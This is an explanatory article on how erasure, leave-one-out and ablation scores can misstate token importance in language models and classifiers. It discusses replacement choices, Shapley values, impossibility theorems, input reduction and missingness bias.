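# Confounds in Erasure and Ablation as Measures of Token Importance

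## Measuring a token's importance by removing it

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Closely related models instead give probabilities for a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

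People who build or audit these models often want to know which input tokens mattered to a particular output. A common method is erasure, in which they delete a token or replace it with something uninformative, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. They treat a large change as evidence that the model relied on the token. Researchers also do this inside the network by overwriting one component's output while the model runs, which they call ablation.

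Erasure requires little more than the ability to run the model, and it resembles a controlled experiment. But it can mislead, because the output may change or stay the same for reasons that have little to do with how the model processed the original text. Understanding why requires a rough picture of how the model turns input into output.

### From tokens to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the components of this design. The model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers, in a table that holds one for every token in the vocabulary. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the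 vector at each position separately.

An attention head does its work in a few steps. At position i it gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one; the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. (In BERT and its relatives, the classifiers in many erasure studies, a head can draw on later tokens too.) The head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a value vector v, and its output is the weighted sum

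o_i = a_i1 · v_1 + a_i2 · v_2 + … + a_ii · v_i

At each position, attention heads and feed-forward networks add their outputs to a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. What one component adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it. A token's influence therefore reaches the output by many routes, and changing one token alters the input to many later components.

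At the end the model multiplies the last vector in the stream by one more matrix, which yields a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

p_w = exp(z_w) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Because of the softmax, a given change in logits changes the probability less when the model is nearly certain. Suppose the model is choosing between two output tokens and one leads by 5 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.993. If erasing an input token reduces that lead by 2 logits, the probability falls to 0.953. If the lead were 1 logit, the same reduction would lower the probability from 0.731 to 0.269. The size of an erasure effect therefore depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities, and on how sure the model was before the erasure.

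### The leave-one-out score

Write f(x) for the probability (or logit) that the model gives to some output when its input is x. The leave-one-out score of token i is

LOO(i) = f(x) − f(x without token i)

The score is positive if removing the token made the output less likely, and negative if it made the output more likely. People usually take a score of zero to mean that the token had no influence, and Ferrando and colleagues state the rule this way. The rule fails when another token can have the same effect on the output.

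In language processing, the method goes back to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016). They erased input words, single dimensions of word vectors and units inside the network, and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. (Their printed formula would give helpful words negative scores, but their tables reverse the sign.) On a set of film-review sentences, "masterpiece" scored highest for a bidirectional LSTM, an older network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. Its score was 104, averaged over the test examples that contain the word. The score is this large partly because the change is divided by the original log-likelihood, which is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1. A fall in probability from 0.99 to about 0.35 is enough to produce a score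 of 104.

Some words scored below zero because erasing them improved the prediction. For example, "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a sentence with a strongly positive label. Li and colleagues used such cases to find words that lead a model into error. This works only because they tracked the correct label. Many later studies track whichever label the model predicted, right or wrong, and so measure something slightly different.

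### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Leave-one-out takes tokens singly. For a whole set of tokens, two measures have become standard through DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the snippets that support each answer. Let r be the tokens that some attribution method ranks as important, and f the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. Then

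comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

If r contains the tokens that the prediction depended on, comprehensiveness should be high, because removing them should weaken the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, despite what its name suggests, because those tokens alone should nearly restore the prediction. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) write both measures with an explicit "Replace" function, because the choice of what replaces the missing tokens determines what is being compared.

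This example uses an invented sentence, "The acting was superb and moving", and a sentiment classifier with invented probabilities. An attribution method has picked out "superb" and "moving", and the experimenter erases tokens by deleting them.

| Input | Probability of "positive" (invented) |
|---|---|
| The acting was superb and moving | 0.95 |
| The acting was and moving | 0.88 |
| The acting was superb and | 0.91 |
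| The acting was and | 0.55 |
| superb moving | 0.93 |
| acting superb and moving | 0.93 |

The leave-one-out score of "superb" is 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07, and that of "moving" is 0.95 − 0.91 = 0.04. Comprehensiveness for the pair is 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. The leave-one-out scores are small because either word nearly suffices when the other is gone, but together the words account for most of the verdict. In the last row, a random baseline, deleting two arbitrary tokens, "The" and "was", lowers the score by 0.02. The text left in the fourth row, "The acting was and", is not a natural sentence, so the 0.40 does not separate the loss of two adjectives from the oddity of what remains.

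DeYoung and colleagues averaged both measures over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%, and reported a random baseline beside them. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, removing random tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.129 for attention weights, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME. Attention's score was therefore only 0.071 above chance. LIME, which runs the model on many perturbed copies of an input and fits a simple model to the results, had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. This is perhaps unsurprising, since both LIME and the test use perturbed inputs.

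Each method in such a comparison must also remove the same amount of text. Some tests turn the attribution score directly into the probability of keeping a token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that in these tests, a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the input and can look better for that reason alone.

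### Attention weights and gradients

The two main rivals to erasure do not alter the input. An attention weight is the share a head gives to one token in its weighted sum. The weight leaves out how long the token's value vector is and which way it points. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, put the missing parts back. In their account, a token's contribution to the attention output at position i is

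c_ij = a_ij × (‖v_j‖ / ‖o_i‖) × cos(o_i, v_j)

that is, the attention weight times the relative length of the value vector times its alignment with the output. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B the first token of a text often drew a large share of the attention and yet contributed very little by this measure.

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a token's embedding shifts slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a common importance score, input times gradient, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes as approximating the token's marginal influence under an infinitesimal change. But removing a word is a much larger change. If the output has levelled off near its maximum, the gradient may be close to zero even for a word whose removal would lower the output.

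Erasure measures the effect of removing a token directly, by running the model on the altered input and recording the output. It also doesn't require knowing the right explanation beforehand, which nobody does for a real model on real text. Researchers therefore use it to evaluate other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention weights in recurrent networks with leave-one-out scores using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and labels. Gradients correlated with leave-one-out scores more strongly than attention weights did, by more than 0.2 on average. In one film review, Jain and Wallace could shift the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction.

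The reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention scores from the parameters that compute them and treated each score as a separate unit. This objection to the swapped weights is fair, and a similar one applies to erasure, which also puts the model in an artificial state. The correlations count against attention only if leave-one-out is itself faithful, an assumption that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are enough to interpret a model.

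Erasure is still used to test other measures of token importance. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests its attributions on models of up to 32 billion parameters by setting the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and then by setting all the others to zero. Cunningham and Muça Cirone zero the value vectors of the chosen tokens in every layer and measure how much worse the model predicts the text. In their main comparison, they did not remove heavily attended tokens with little meaning of their own, such as the marker at the start of a text, reasoning that this would disproportionately penalise attention-based measures. The exemption is reasonable, but it means that the test relied on their judgment about which tokens to exempt.

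### Three questions in one word

Much of the trouble comes from using the word "importance" for three different questions: whether the output would change without the token, whether the model used the token, and whether the token carries information about the right answer. Erasure in an unchanged model addresses only the first, but people tend to report the result as an answer to one of the other two.

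The change in output when a token is removed can understate how much the model used that token if another token has the same effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the problem with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered if either one had not thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time identifies neither as a cause. Mueller applies the example to the components of a network, but "superb" and "moving" are in a similar position. The analogy is imperfect because, as Mueller concedes, nobody had yet demonstrated exact duplication in large language models, where the effects of several causes usually add up and removing any one of them changes the output somewhat. Overlap between tokens is therefore more likely to produce a score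 that is too small than a score of zero, as with the 0.07 and 0.04 above. A score can also be too large. Deleting a comma shifts every later token by one place, which may change the output even if the comma itself played no part in the prediction.

How informative a token is about the right answer depends on the data, and a model may ignore an informative token. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey records on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not among its inputs. They computed Shapley values, which average what a feature adds over all the orders in which one could reveal the features. Body mass index got no credit when they broke the correlations between features, but it did when they inferred the unknown features from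 the known ones, because it correlates with features that the model uses.

Chen and colleagues hold that both answers are right, for different people. A refused loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, while a biologist looking for disease genes cares little which of two correlated genes a particular model happened to pick. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) makes the same distinction between the engineer, who wants to understand the model, and the scientist, who wants to understand the phenomenon being modelled. For most questions about a language model's behaviour, the engineer's sense of importance is the relevant one.

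A trained model can depend on an input feature that its task does not require, as an experiment by Li and colleagues shows. Their classifiers took GloVe vectors, a published set of numerical word representations, as input. Erasure showed that one of the fifty dimensions, number 31, dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained the classifiers, number 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop.

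An erasure score can differ from the model's actual reliance on a token for four reasons. The altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so some of the change in output reflects the input's strangeness. The score also depends on what replaces the token, whether a gap, a mask symbol, a vector of zeros or another word. Retraining on altered inputs makes them familiar, but the scores then describe a different model. Finally, the output may barely change even though the model used the token, because other tokens carry the same information or later components compensate for what is missing (self-repair).

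## What removal means in theory

The leave-one-out score subtracts f(x without token i) from f(x). A model is a function of a complete input, so f(x without token i) is undefined until someone decides what goes in the missing token's place. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) builds a general framework on this observation and fits 26 existing explanation methods into it, including LIME and the popular SHAP, which is based on the Shapley values explained below.

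The framework covers any input that divides into features, which may be pixels, a patient's age and weight, or tokens. Let S be the set of features that stay and x_S their values. Removing the rest requires a new function F that returns a prediction from x_S alone. F must agree with the model when every feature is present, so that F(x) = f(x), and its value must not depend on the features that have gone. For one and the same model, many functions meet both conditions:

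| Replacement | What fills the gap | F(x_S) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | the number 0 | f(x_S, 0) |
| Default | fixed values r that the user picks | f(x_S, r) |
| Marginal | values drawn from the data without regard to x_S | average of f(x_S, X_rest) |
| Conditional | values drawn from cases in the data that share x_S | average of f(x_S, X_rest), given X_S = x_S |
| Separate models | nothing, since each subset has its own trained model | f_S(x_S) |

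Some common methods fail the second condition. Blurring part of a photograph leaves a trace of large objects such as mountains. For categorical data in tables, LIME samples a replacement that must differ from the original value, so the replacement carries information about the original. Covert and colleagues conclude that neither method fully removes the feature. Swapping a word for its antonym would fail for the same reason.

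Deleting a token from a language model's input also replaces one complete input with another, even though the model accepts texts of different lengths. The new input is the shorter text with its remaining tokens closed up. Deleting a word to get "The acting was and moving" is as much a choice of replacement as putting a mask symbol in the word's place.

Three choices define a method in this framework: what replaces the removed features, which quantity to measure, and how to combine the results for many subsets into one score per feature. The quantity may be a probability, a logit or the loss on the correct label. If u(S) is the measured quantity when only the features in S are kept, leave-one-out scores feature i as u(all) − u(all except i). The three choices are independent, so two studies can both report "erasure" and share none of them.

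### Either input or both

Two small functions of inputs a and b show what leave-one-out detects and what it misses. Each input can be 0 or 1, and both inputs are 1 in the case to explain. Removing an input means replacing it with 0.

| Inputs kept | a OR b | a AND b |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| a only | 1 | 0 |
| b only | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

For OR, removing either input leaves the output at 1, so each input has a leave-one-out score of 1 − 1 = 0. For AND, removing either input lowers the output to 0, so each scores 1 − 0 = 1. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 1 in both functions, yet the single scores add up to 0 for OR and 2 for AND. The pair "superb" and "moving" in the film review behaved much like OR. A phrase such as "not bad" is closer to AND, because it is praise only if both words are there.

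Shapley values correct the totals. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way of dividing a group's winnings among its members. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ u(S and i) − u(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The weights make this the average of what i adds over every order of revealing the features.

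Two inputs can be added in two orders. In OR, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores ½. In AND, the first input adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again scores ½. All four scores are the same, so nobody could tell from them which function produced the output.

This follows directly from two properties that people value in the method. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with everything present and the output with everything removed (game theorists call this efficiency), and they treat interchangeable features alike. Two interchangeable inputs that share a total of 1 must therefore get ½ each, whatever the output is when only one is removed. Covert and colleagues prefer Shapley values to single removals because single removals ignore interactions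 and can give a group of correlated features scores near zero. That is a good reason for using Shapley values to divide credit. But someone who wants to know whether one token can substitute for another learns more from seeing two leave-one-out scores of 0 and a joint effect of 1.

Even the four Shapley values of 0.5 depend on what replaces a missing input. Suppose the functions and inputs stay the same, but a fair coin flip, rather than 0, replaces each missing input. With both inputs missing, OR averages 0.75 and AND averages 0.25. The Shapley values become 0.125 each for OR and 0.375 each for AND, and the leave-one-out scores for AND fall from 1 to 0.5.

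Shapley values also take far more computation than leave-one-out. A sentence of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so practical methods estimate the average from a sample of them, whereas leave-one-out needs only 20 altered inputs.

### An unused input that copies a used one

The choice of replacement matters most when features are correlated, as words in a text are. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. The function is f(x1, x2) = x1, so the second input has no effect on the output. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 always equals x1. In the case to be explained, both inputs are 1.

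Conditional replacement replaces a removed input with values that occur alongside the remaining inputs. If x1 is removed and x2 = 1 is kept, the only possible value for x1 is 1, so the output remains 1. Marginal replacement draws x1 without looking at x2, so half the draws are 0 and the output averages 0.5.

| Inputs kept | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
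| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional replacement, the Shapley value of x2 is ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25, and the same sum gives 0.25 for x1. So x2 receives half of the credit even though the function never uses it. Marginal replacement gives ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, which matches the function's formula, but it evaluates f at x1 = 0, x2 = 1, a combination that cannot occur.

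The contrast is starker in leave-one-out scores, which are 0.5 and 0 with marginal replacement but both 0 with conditional replacement. Conditional replacement thus gives a score of 0 even to the input that alone determines the output. The same can happen in text. If someone replaces "Angeles" in "He flew to Los Angeles" with a word that fits the context, that word will nearly always be "Angeles" again, and the output will hardly change, however much the model relied on the word. A word drawn at random from elsewhere would produce nonsense such as "He flew to Los spoon".

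### The dispute over conditional and marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues regard marginal replacement as correct in principle. They distinguish a feature of some object in the world from the number that a person feeds into the algorithm. In the world x1 and x2 may always agree, but nobody has to feed in numbers that agree. The causes of the output are the numbers fed in, and the effect of setting some of them is the average output when the others keep their usual distribution. In the notation of the causality researcher Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes,

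E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = average of f(x_S, X_rest)

which is marginal replacement. (Writers on this subject therefore often say "interventional" for marginal and "observational" for conditional.) The argument needs no knowledge of how the features influence one another in the world. It was aimed at SHAP, whose original theory called for conditional averages while its software used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation had been the right quantity all along, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional average were a mistake.

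They also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and found that marginal replacement came closer than conditional replacement to the true contribution of each feature. This adds little to the argument, because conditional replacement could not have come closer under their definition. They defined the true contribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which Chen and colleagues show is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

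The argument for conditional replacement is that a classifier's output estimates the probability of a label given all the features, so F(x_S) ought to estimate its probability given only the features that remain. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given data distribution, only the conditional average is consistent with both the model and the laws of probability. (Replacing missing features with zeros also obeys those laws, but only for an imaginary distribution in which those features are always zero.) If the model is also optimal, an explanation based on its average loss measures how much information the features carry about the label. These results describe the data as much as the model, so a feature the model doesn't use may look important. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people interested in how the model computes its predictions may prefer an interventional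 approach.

Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland also favoured conditional replacement, for use in risk management. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they objected that the marginal kind evaluates the model at points that never occur and gives implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. An extension of the copied input shows how. Take the family of functions

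f_c(x1, x2) = (1 − c) · x1 + c · x2

where c can be any number, and c = 0 is the function above. Since x1 and x2 always agree, every member of the family gives the right answer on every input that occurs, and no test on real data could tell one from another. Conditional Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.25 for all of them. Marginal Shapley values are (1 − c)/2 and c/2, so for c = 3 they are −1 and 1.5, although the output itself only ever moves between 0 and 1. Those large numbers are not errors, because f_3 does return 3 when x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. They describe the function correctly in a region that the data never reach. The dispute is over whether behaviour in that region should count.

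Chen and colleagues argue that marginal and conditional replacement suit different purposes, and they tested this with two cases. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell far more when the ranking came from marginal replacement. This test favours marginal replacement by design, because resetting one feature while leaving the rest alone is itself an intervention, but that is also the kind of change that matters to a refused applicant. The second case used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that tends to select one of several correlated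 features and drop the others, so it helped that conditional replacement spreads credit back over the group.

Others have proposed compromises between the two positions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes counting a feature's total effect, including its effects on other features, and splitting it into direct and indirect parts. This requires at least a partial causal order of the features, which is hard to specify for the words of a sentence. Another proposal keeps the interventional quantity but averages only over combinations that occur in the data. For the copied input this gives 0.25 and 0.25 again, because x1 = 1 is the only value that occurs with x2 = 1.

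*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the choice between the two kinds of average as a matter of ongoing debate and noted that conditional averages are harder to estimate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the two as answers to separate questions, one about forcing a feature to another value and one about observing it at that value. Anyone who erases tokens to find out what the model does with them is asking the first question and has to accept evidence from inputs that may never occur.

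### What the score means in one fixed model

Hase and colleagues reject, in its usual form, the complaint that a fall in the model's confidence on such inputs could come from either the loss of information or the strangeness of the altered text. For a single trained model, the two runs differ only in the replaced tokens, so the replacement caused the change. Asking what the output would have been if the altered input had resembled the training data is asking about a different model, one trained on different data.

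Hase and colleagues argue that the problem lies in how readers interpret the score. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a token as evidence. But when the altered input is unlike anything in training, the score also reflects the network's random initial weights and settings that its designers chose. Hase and colleagues call such a score socially misaligned, a term from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg for an explanation that conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

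Their example is a classifier of single words. Suppose someone trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary and then scores each word by putting BERT's mask symbol in its place. Every altered input is now the same, a lone MASK, so the score of a word w is

score(w) = f(w) − f(MASK)

The dictionary has no entry for MASK, so the classifier did not learn its output for MASK from the data. For example, suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but the first gives MASK 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90. The importance of "superb" is then 0.48 in the first run and 0.08 in the second, even if the two classifiers agree on every word in the dictionary. The family f_c has the same weakness because the data do not determine c.

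The example is more convincing about the size of scores than about their order. Since f(MASK) is the same for every word, it shifts all the scores for "positive" by the same amount and doesn't change the words' ranking. In a longer text, each erasure produces a different input, and the unlearned part of the answer may vary between inputs, so the ranking could be distorted too. BERT also does have some experience of the symbol, because its original training consisted largely of guessing masked words from their context. However, that training had nothing to do with sentiment, and a lone MASK has no context to guess from.

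The first step of the argument is sound, but it establishes less than it seems to. A replacement removes one token and inserts another, so a fall from 0.98 to 0.50 doesn't show how much each change contributed. The score correctly compares "superb" with MASK, but it becomes misleading when a reader takes it to describe "superb" alone. An experimenter can learn more without changing the model by trying several replacements and seeing which results hold across them.

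The second step depends on a claim about what people expect. Hase and colleagues suggest this claim but don't test it, and they acknowledge that different groups may read the scores differently. The claim seems right for someone reading a heat map of important words, but less clearly so for an engineer whose system will receive documents with blanked-out names and who wants to know how that model responds to blanks, whatever the reason.

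Their remedy is to include inputs with most of the tokens removed in the model's training. They do not promise that this eliminates the influence of the random start, and no remedy of this kind could. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. The proof requires only two equally good models that rely on the features in opposite orders. The functions x1 and x2 in the copied-input case are such a pair, so a ranking that stays the same for both is wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, none of which required a mask symbol. A score that changes with the random start may therefore accurately reflect a difference between two models.

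### What the impossibility theorems prove

Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about removal-based explanations in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*. They fix an input with n features and a way of removing them. Each feature can be kept or removed, which gives 2^n patterns, and the model has an output for each. An explanation is a simpler function g of the same patterns, taken from a class G of functions that people can read, such as all sums with one weight per token. An explanation is efficient at a pattern if g gives the same output there as the model, and a method is consistent if it returns the same g for every pattern. The theorem states that for any method, there is a model on which the method is either inconsistent or not efficient at some pattern.

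To prove this, suppose a model f lies outside G. A consistent method returns a single g from G for all the patterns. If g agreed with f on every pattern, the two would be the same function and f would belong to G, which contradicts the assumption.

OR and AND illustrate the theorem. In both functions, each input has a Shapley value of ½, and these values add up to the correct output when both inputs are present or both are absent. When only one input is present, they predict 0.5, but the output is 1 for OR and 0 for AND. In a film review that Zhang and colleagues examined, SHAP gave the word "very" a weight of 15.0%, but removing it lowered the output by only 6.6%.

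The theorem requires only that some model lies outside the class of readable explanations. It assumes nothing about training, language or strange inputs, and would hold even if the model had been trained on every possible gap. If the model is itself a weighted sum of its inputs, though, one set of weights can be right for every pattern. A larger class G also helps. With a product term added, OR is exactly a + b − ab and AND is exactly ab, but a full set of such terms for n tokens has 2^n members, too many for a person to read. The theorem also does not give the size of the error, which may be small. Zhang and colleagues developed methods that allow some product terms and some inconsistency, and reduced the error by a factor of up to 31.8 compared with other techniques.

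The theorem rules out, for models in general, using a list of token scores to predict what will happen when different tokens are missing. A single leave-one-out score is unaffected because it describes only one comparison.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more negative result under stricter conditions. It applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature's score depends on that feature alone. SHAP meets both conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously, that some of the baseline lies away from the input, and that the class of possible models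 includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of neural networks does. (Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values.) Under these conditions, for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model gives the feature that score and behaves that way. A person who sees only the score can do no better than guess whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when the feature changes slightly. Even a score of zero does not show that the model is insensitive to the feature.

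This result describes the worst case over all models in the class, and attribution methods might do better on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested neural networks trained on real tables and images, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients still performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables.

This theorem does not cover leave-one-out, because leave-one-out is not a complete method, as its totals of 0 for OR and 2 for AND show. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a procedure similar to erasure, in which the experimenter decides exactly which change in the input matters and then runs the model on inputs that contain that change. An experimenter can insert a mask symbol to learn how the model responds to one. To learn the effect of some other change, such as a different word in the same place, the experimenter has to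 run that input instead.

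## Erasing tokens from an unchanged model

Most erasure studies change the input to a trained model but not the model itself. Experiments on question-answering systems, image classifiers and large language models show that models often respond to the damaged input itself instead of ignoring what is missing and working from the rest. The scores are then hard to interpret, because this response can affect them more than the loss of the erased parts does.

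### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, turned leave-one-out around. Instead of deleting the words with high scores to make a prediction fail, they deleted the words with low scores to find out how little text would keep it going. If low-scoring words really are unimportant, the words left at the end should be the ones that the prediction rests on. They called the procedure input reduction:

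1. Record the model's prediction for the full input.
2. Compute each word's leave-one-out score for that prediction.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Return to step 2 with the shortened text, and stop just before the prediction changes.

To save computation, they estimated the scores from gradients, which picked the same words as running the model once for every word. They also tried several candidate deletions at each step to find the shortest input that kept the prediction.

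Feng and colleagues tested three systems, all of which processed text with recurrent networks rather than transformers. On the SQuAD dataset, the system answers a question by marking a span in a paragraph. On SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither, and on VQA, it answers a question about an image. They shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. The shortened text averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The systems' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

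In one SQuAD example, the paragraph describes how John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and how Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. After erasing tokens reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the remaining words meant anything to people. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had got right and gave the full inputs to one group of crowd workers and the reduced inputs to another. They also showed workers two shortened versions of the same input, one produced by input reduction and the other cut to the same length by deleting random words, and asked which they preferred.

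| Task | Human accuracy, full input (%) | Human accuracy, reduced input (%) | Preferred to random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, which credits partly correct answers) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 | 49.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 61.6 |

Except on VQA, people had little or no preference for the words that input reduction kept. Their accuracy was less uniform. They did almost as well on the "neither" cases as before, perhaps because "neither" is a natural answer when a sentence has almost nothing in it.

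One reduction path shows how this affects ordinary leave-one-out scores. In the source paragraph, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the reduction removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, nobody can tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence in where the answer begins rose from 0.90 to 0.92. It was 0.93 when the question had been reduced to "Where did practice Super?" and dropped to 0.40 only when "Where" was also removed.

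Removing words also changed the scores of those that remained. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. A leave-one-out score therefore applies to a word only in one particular text, and deleting a supposedly unimportant neighbour can reverse it.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence. Training had rewarded the models for confidence in the right answer on complete inputs, but never for uncertainty about fragments.

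### Missingness bias

Input reduction searches for deletions that preserve the prediction, so it finds extreme cases. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, removed parts of images at random and found that classifiers' predictions drift systematically towards certain classes as more of the image goes missing. They named this drift missingness bias.

Their main example was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and so cannot handle a hole in it. They blacked out square patches of photographs instead. When half of each photograph was covered, the network's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network seems to have been classifying the mask. Its predictions changed quickly even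 when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first.

The bias also affected explanations from LIME, which also blanks out parts of the input. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight blanking colours, and the regions it ranked highest with different colours overlapped hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. They then removed the top-ranked regions to see how fast the prediction flipped. It flipped at about the same rate whether they removed regions chosen by LIME for that network, by LIME for a different network, or at random, so on this network the erasure test could not distinguish a good explanation from a random choice of regions.

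A vision transformer did much better, and its predictions stayed spread over many classes. It cuts an image into tokens that each carry a code for their position, so the researchers could remove tokens entirely without moving the others. Deleting a word from a text normally does move the others, though Jain and colleagues assumed that words are just as easy to remove. In later measurements on a language model, deletion was not harmless.

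Those measurements come from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Jain and colleagues had compared the class frequencies before and after masking and tracked their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Sridhar and colleagues express the shift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

bias = Σ_c p_masked(c) · ln[ p_masked(c) / p_clean(c) ]

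Here p_clean(c) is the share of unaltered inputs for which the model's top answer is c, and p_masked(c) is the same share after masking. The result is 0 if the shares are identical, and grows as the differences between them increase.

For example, suppose a classifier labels 100 film reviews and calls 50 positive and 50 negative. After someone masks half of the words, it calls 20 positive and 80 negative. The bias is

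0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193

The measure counts only totals, so opposite changes cancel out. If masking had turned 20 positive reviews negative and 20 negative ones positive, 40 answers would have changed and the bias would be 0. The bias can also be high when the classifier responds sensibly. If it calls 60% of the complete reviews negative, its best guess with every word masked is "negative" each time, which gives a bias of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. A high value at heavy masking is therefore weak evidence of a problem. A shift is stronger evidence when the relevant part of the input is still there, as in the brain scans that Sridhar and colleagues tested, where the classifier shifted towards "healthy" although the tumour was still visible.

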